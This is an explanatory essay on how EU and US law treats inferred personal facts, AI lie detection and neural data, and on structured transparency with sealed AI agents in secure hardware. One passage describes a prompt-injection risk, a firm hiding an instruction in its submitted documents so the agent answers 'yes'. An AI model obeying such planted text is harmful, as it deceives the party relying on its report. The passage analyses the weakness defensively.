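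The institute also describes a courier company that tracks its staff's work phones and notices one employee's regular lunchtime visits to a health clinic. The company has a good reason to record its couriers' locations, and the record itself contains nothing about anyone's health.

### Inferred facts in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives some facts extra protection. Organisations may not process data revealing a person's ethnic origin, politics, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

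A Lithuanian case tested whether the EU's extra protection for sensitive data covers facts that somebody has to deduce. Lithuania made the heads of publicly funded bodies declare their private interests, and an ethics commission had to publish much of each declaration online, including details of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal that someone is gay. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that publishing data from which others can deduce sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. The judges reasoned that the extra protection would lose its effect if it excluded data that reveal such facts indirectly.

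The court applied the same approach to Meta in 2023. Meta collected data about its users' visits to other websites and linked it to their accounts. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) records the ruling that this counts as processing sensitive data if it can reveal a sensitive trait. The GDPR relaxes its ban on such processing for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but the court held that visiting a website doesn't make the visit public. Clicking a "Like" button makes the click public only if the user has explicitly chosen to share such clicks with an unlimited number of people.

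These rulings protect people against inference in principle, but they become harder to apply as AI improves. If data count as sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive trait from them, a few years of forum posts or restaurant bills probably qualify. Few organisations treat such data as carefully as medical records.

A plan to join a union or have an operation would reveal information in the GDPR's special categories, but most intentions, such as a plan to resign, would not. An inference about a named employee's plans is still personal data, so the employer needs a legal ground for making it. Employers may rely on their "legitimate interests", but the Meta ruling set three conditions for that company: it had to tell users what the interest was, process only what was strictly necessary, and show that users' rights did not outweigh the interest. An employer that scanned everyone's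 emails for signs of resignation would probably fail the necessity condition if an anonymous staff survey would work nearly as well.

Inferred facts nearly lost their extra protection in 2025. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025), a leaked draft from the European Commission, the EU's executive, would have limited that protection to data that "directly reveal" a trait. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the courier company could then have kept its conclusion about the employee's health and used it in promotion decisions. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal that November. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

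The rest of the proposal is still under negotiation. One part would let sensitive data remain in AI systems when removing it would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this would weaken protection for inferred facts as well as explicit ones.

Under another part, data would not always have counted as personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. A company could then have treated a set of pseudonymous posts as non-personal even though a buyer with an AI agent could cheaply attach names to many of them.

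On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the states rejected the new definition of personal data but agreed to let developers use sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Until the two sides agree on a text, the GDPR and the court's reading of it stay as they are.

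### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also protects job applicants and staff on probation, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* puts the maximum fine for companies that break the ban at €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

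The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to software that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A voice analyser that claimed to detect whether an employee was planning to leave would therefore probably be illegal. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The ban doesn't cover the content of written text. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), explains that software that infers emotions from this content doesn't use biometric data. The way someone types does count as biometric data, so the ban stops an employer from inferring an employee's mood from the rhythm of her keystrokes, but not from the words she types. The ban therefore covers faces and voices, which have been poor guides to lying, but not text, from which AI can infer many personal traits well.

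Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, so a company could still analyse a customer's voice during a sales call, subject to the Act's other rules.

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if police, border or asylum authorities intend to use them as "polygraphs or similar tools" (quoted in SpringLex, 2024). Authorities may use high-risk systems, but developers must manage the risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Systems for evaluating job candidates are also high-risk, which would cover a text-based lie detector sold to employers.

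Those duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reported that the Council had proposed both dates in March. The Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply if they are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A border agency that introduced an AI lie detector in December 2026 could therefore have until August 2030.

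### American lie detector laws

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or applicants. It exempts government employers, so the Pentagon can test its own staff, and it lets private firms use polygraphs in some cases, such as theft investigations.

Massachusetts has a stricter law. It defines lie detector tests to include written exams as well as devices, if an employer uses them to detect deception or judge honesty. The law exempts police tests in criminal investigations. Employers must also tell applicants on the application form that such tests are illegal. Employers who don't may owe at least $500 per violation and three times any lost wages, according to the law firm Barclay Damon. Violations of the law can also be crimes.

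Job applicants have tried to apply this law to AI. In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a job at CVS, a pharmacy chain, which had him record video answers to questions, including one about integrity. He alleged that CVS used HireVue software to assess the recordings, and that this amounted to a lie detector test. New England Biz Law Update (2024) reports that Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss his claim that CVS should have given him the notice the law requires. CVS argued that the missing notice hadn't harmed him, but Saris found he had plausibly alleged that he took the interview because he wasn't given the notice, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The case settled in July 2024, and Baker's lawyers soon sued two more retailers, according to Jones Day (2024). Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector test.

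A similar suit against the bank JPMorgan Chase failed in October 2025. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), the court found that the applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had not alleged enough to suggest that the bank used his interview to assess his truthfulness. The law firm Fisher Phillips cautioned employers against treating the ruling as an all-clear.

The decision shows that applicants need some evidence about the interview software to get a lawsuit past its first stage, but the employer holds that evidence. Someone taking a polygraph test knows what the machine is for, while an applicant talking to a webcam can't tell whether software is scoring honesty, vocabulary or nothing at all. A duty to disclose what an AI interview measures would help more than a higher fine.

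### Brain data

According to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, five American states had passed laws on neural data by mid-2026: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. California's law covers information from measuring nervous system activity. People can tell a business to use this information only as reasonably needed to provide what they asked for. The law excludes anything inferred from non-neural sources, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) notes. These rules therefore apply to a company that learns from a headband that a customer is anxious, but not to one that learns it from her messages.

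Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* discusses how lawmakers can define neural data when the category could include anything that reveals mental activity. A definition that broad would cover most of what people write and do. Some newer bills include information derived from behaviour and others exclude it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*. Most of the 2026 bills leave enforcement to state attorneys general, though the law firm Cooley (2026) lists some in Illinois and Vermont that would let individuals sue.

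The earlier laws protect brain data but don't regulate the AI that might analyse them, a medical director at the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News. Rules on collection suit brain data better than purchases or forum posts, because people don't leave recordings of their brains behind in daily life. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, worried about what companies might be able to read in five years from recordings they make today. Limiting collection now also limits what they could learn later.

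### Private questions to a chatbot

Suppose an employee says she plans to stay, and her employer wants to know whether she means it. The table shows how three of these laws would apply to different methods of checking, if she worked where each law is in force.

| Employer's method | EU ban on emotion recognition at work | Massachusetts lie detector law | California neural data law |
|---|---|---|---|
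| Software judges her honesty from her voice | Probably banned | Banned | Doesn't apply |
| A headband records her brain activity to judge her honesty | Probably banned | Banned | She can limit the use |
| A chatbot judges the honesty of her written answer | Doesn't apply | Probably banned | Doesn't apply |
| A chatbot predicts from her emails whether she will resign | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

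The last method needs no special equipment and never tests her honesty. The GDPR would still apply to it in the EU, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but they would first have to find out about it. A manager can paste a few emails into a chatbot, read the answer and close the window. If she later asks what data the company holds about her, the company may find nothing.

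The AI Act's high-risk rules have a similar problem because they depend on a system's intended purpose, and developers don't sell general chatbots as polygraphs. An authority that repurposes a chatbot as a polygraph can become subject to the developer's legal duties, but enforcement again depends on someone noticing the new use.

These laws would not stop a husband from asking a chatbot whether his wife's messages suggest she is planning to leave him. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Massachusetts law applies only to employers, and California's applies only to businesses. A regulator could press the chatbot's supplier to make it refuse such requests, but the husband could switch to an openly available model on his own computer.

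Enforcement is more promising when someone acts on an inference. A dismissal or a rejected loan leaves a record, and the person affected has a reason to complain. A court can demand the manager's chatbot history or require the company to show that it had another reason for the decision. This works only for decisions that the law already lets people challenge, so it would do little to help the wife.

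### Releasing one answer

Structured transparency lets people learn one agreed fact from private data and nothing else, instead of forbidding them to learn from it. Andrew Trask and colleagues set out the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), using a name suggested by the researcher Eric Drexler. They wrote that their methods "are not complete solutions in and of themselves", but thought the methods could let people use sensitive information with less risk of misuse.

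Imagine a carmaker and a battery maker that are each about to spend $50 million on neighbouring factories. Either investment will be wasted if the other firm leaves. Both say that they plan to stay until at least 2030, and neither wants to show the other its strategy papers, which also contain prices and designs. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on one question: do both firms' approved plans keep their factories open until 2030? They also agree which documents count and which software will read them.
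2. They load the software into secure hardware, a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't look into.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the software it is running, and each firm checks that this is the version they agreed on. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. Each firm encrypts its documents so that only the protected hardware can unlock them, and sends them in.
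5. The software reads both sets, releases "yes" or "no" to both firms, and deletes the documents.
6. An outside auditor keeps a log of the question, the software version and the answer, but never sees the documents.

If the answer is "yes", each firm knows that the other's papers match its promise. If the answer is "no", a firm that plans to stay learns that the other plans to leave, but a firm that plans to leave learns nothing about the other, because its own plan guarantees a "no".

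The framework has five parts, and the arrangement has to satisfy all of them:

| Part | What it means for the two firms |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody else can read a firm's documents |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out more from the answer than the firms agreed to reveal |
| Input verification | The documents are genuine and complete |
| Output verification | The agreed software produced the answer |
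| Flow governance | Neither firm can change the question or the rules alone |

Encryption protects the documents on their way to the computer, but ordinary software has to decrypt them before it can read them. Secure hardware protects them during that step. Phones already use it to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true, could remove the need to trust a chip, but the same paper says such proofs take too much computation to be practical for AI models. Secure hardware adds much less overhead. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a slowdown of less than 7% for language models on one generation of Nvidia chips.

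Both firms still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *zk-Agreements* (2025) proposes checking private contract terms in this way and publishing only a proof of the result. It explicitly does not address physical tampering, or most side channels (clues such as how long a calculation takes). The two firms should therefore not keep the machine at either factory.

### AI as the trusted reader

A simple program could compare two closing dates typed into a form. Real plans are spread over board minutes, budgets and emails, and somebody has to judge whether these describe a decision or only a scenario. The firms could hire a human auditor, but the auditor would remember the prices and designs. An AI agent can read everything and then be deleted along with its memory. *Conditional Recall* studies agents that negotiate and disclose information inside secure hardware, and *When Agents Handle Secrets*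 (2026) surveys related designs.

The firms have more to check with an agent than with a simple program. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), a company that wants to trust an agent's output must verify which model it runs on, which tools it uses and which other agents take part. If the agent could search the web, it might look up the cost of closing a battery factory, and the search company would learn something the firms meant to keep secret.

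The carmaker could also hide an instruction in its documents for the agent to answer "yes". The battery maker would never see it, because the seal that protects legitimate secrets would also hide the instruction. Remote attestation wouldn't help, since it proves only that the agreed software is running and doesn't test whether that software is easy to fool.

Even an AI system that reports its inferences accurately will sometimes infer the wrong intention. If few firms plan to leave, many of the firms it identifies as planning to leave will have planned to stay. A wrongly identified firm can clear its name only by showing someone the documents it wanted to protect.

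### False documents and repeated questions

Secure hardware can't verify that the documents are genuine. The battery maker could submit last year's strategy and leave out the board's decision to move. Trask's framework requires input verification, and an outside accountant could provide some of it by signing the board minutes when the board approves them. The agent could also compare the plan with leases, payroll and supplier contracts. By the same consistency argument, this check is strongest for large organisations whose records other parties hold, and nearly useless for an employee who has told nobody that she plans to resign.

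A true answer can also go out of date, because either firm can change its plan the next morning. The check therefore helps with hidden information but not with Fearon's commitment problem. The firms would still want a contract under which the first to leave before 2030 pays compensation.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but *n* answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. If the battery maker might close its factory in any of the next 64 months, the carmaker can identify the month with six questions, by asking each time whether the closure falls in the first half of the months still possible.

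The firms could have the software give a wrong answer at random a quarter of the time. But if the carmaker asks the same question 11 times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 97% of the time. To prevent this, the software would have to store its first answer and repeat it, even when the question is reworded. A limit on the number of questions is simpler, but it has to apply to the combined total from all customers. Otherwise six customers could ask one question each and share the results.

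More participants can make a single answer safer. If 20 firms on an industrial estate ask whether all of them plan to stay, a "no" doesn't reveal which firms plan to leave.

### Choosing the question and refusing to answer

The carmaker and the battery maker can negotiate over the question because each needs the other, but a job applicant usually can't. An employer could ask her to let a sealed agent read her messages and report only whether she plans to have a child in the next two years. Even if every technical part of the system worked, and her messages were encrypted and then deleted, the employer would still learn something he shouldn't. Limiting the agent to one question doesn't make that question acceptable, so somebody other than the employer has to decide which questions are allowed. The same imbalance of power exists between a government and a citizen.

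Structured transparency may also make it harder to refuse. If an employer asks to read all of an applicant's messages, she can reasonably object that they contain private matters unrelated to the job. If software will release only one word, she loses that objection, and her refusal looks more like an admission. Each applicant with a welcome answer has a reason to accept the test, which is how unravelling begins. A legal right to decline wouldn't protect the others. The Massachusetts approach is better suited because it forbids employers to use the test at all, although lawmakers would have to extend it from honesty tests to sealed readings of people's plans.
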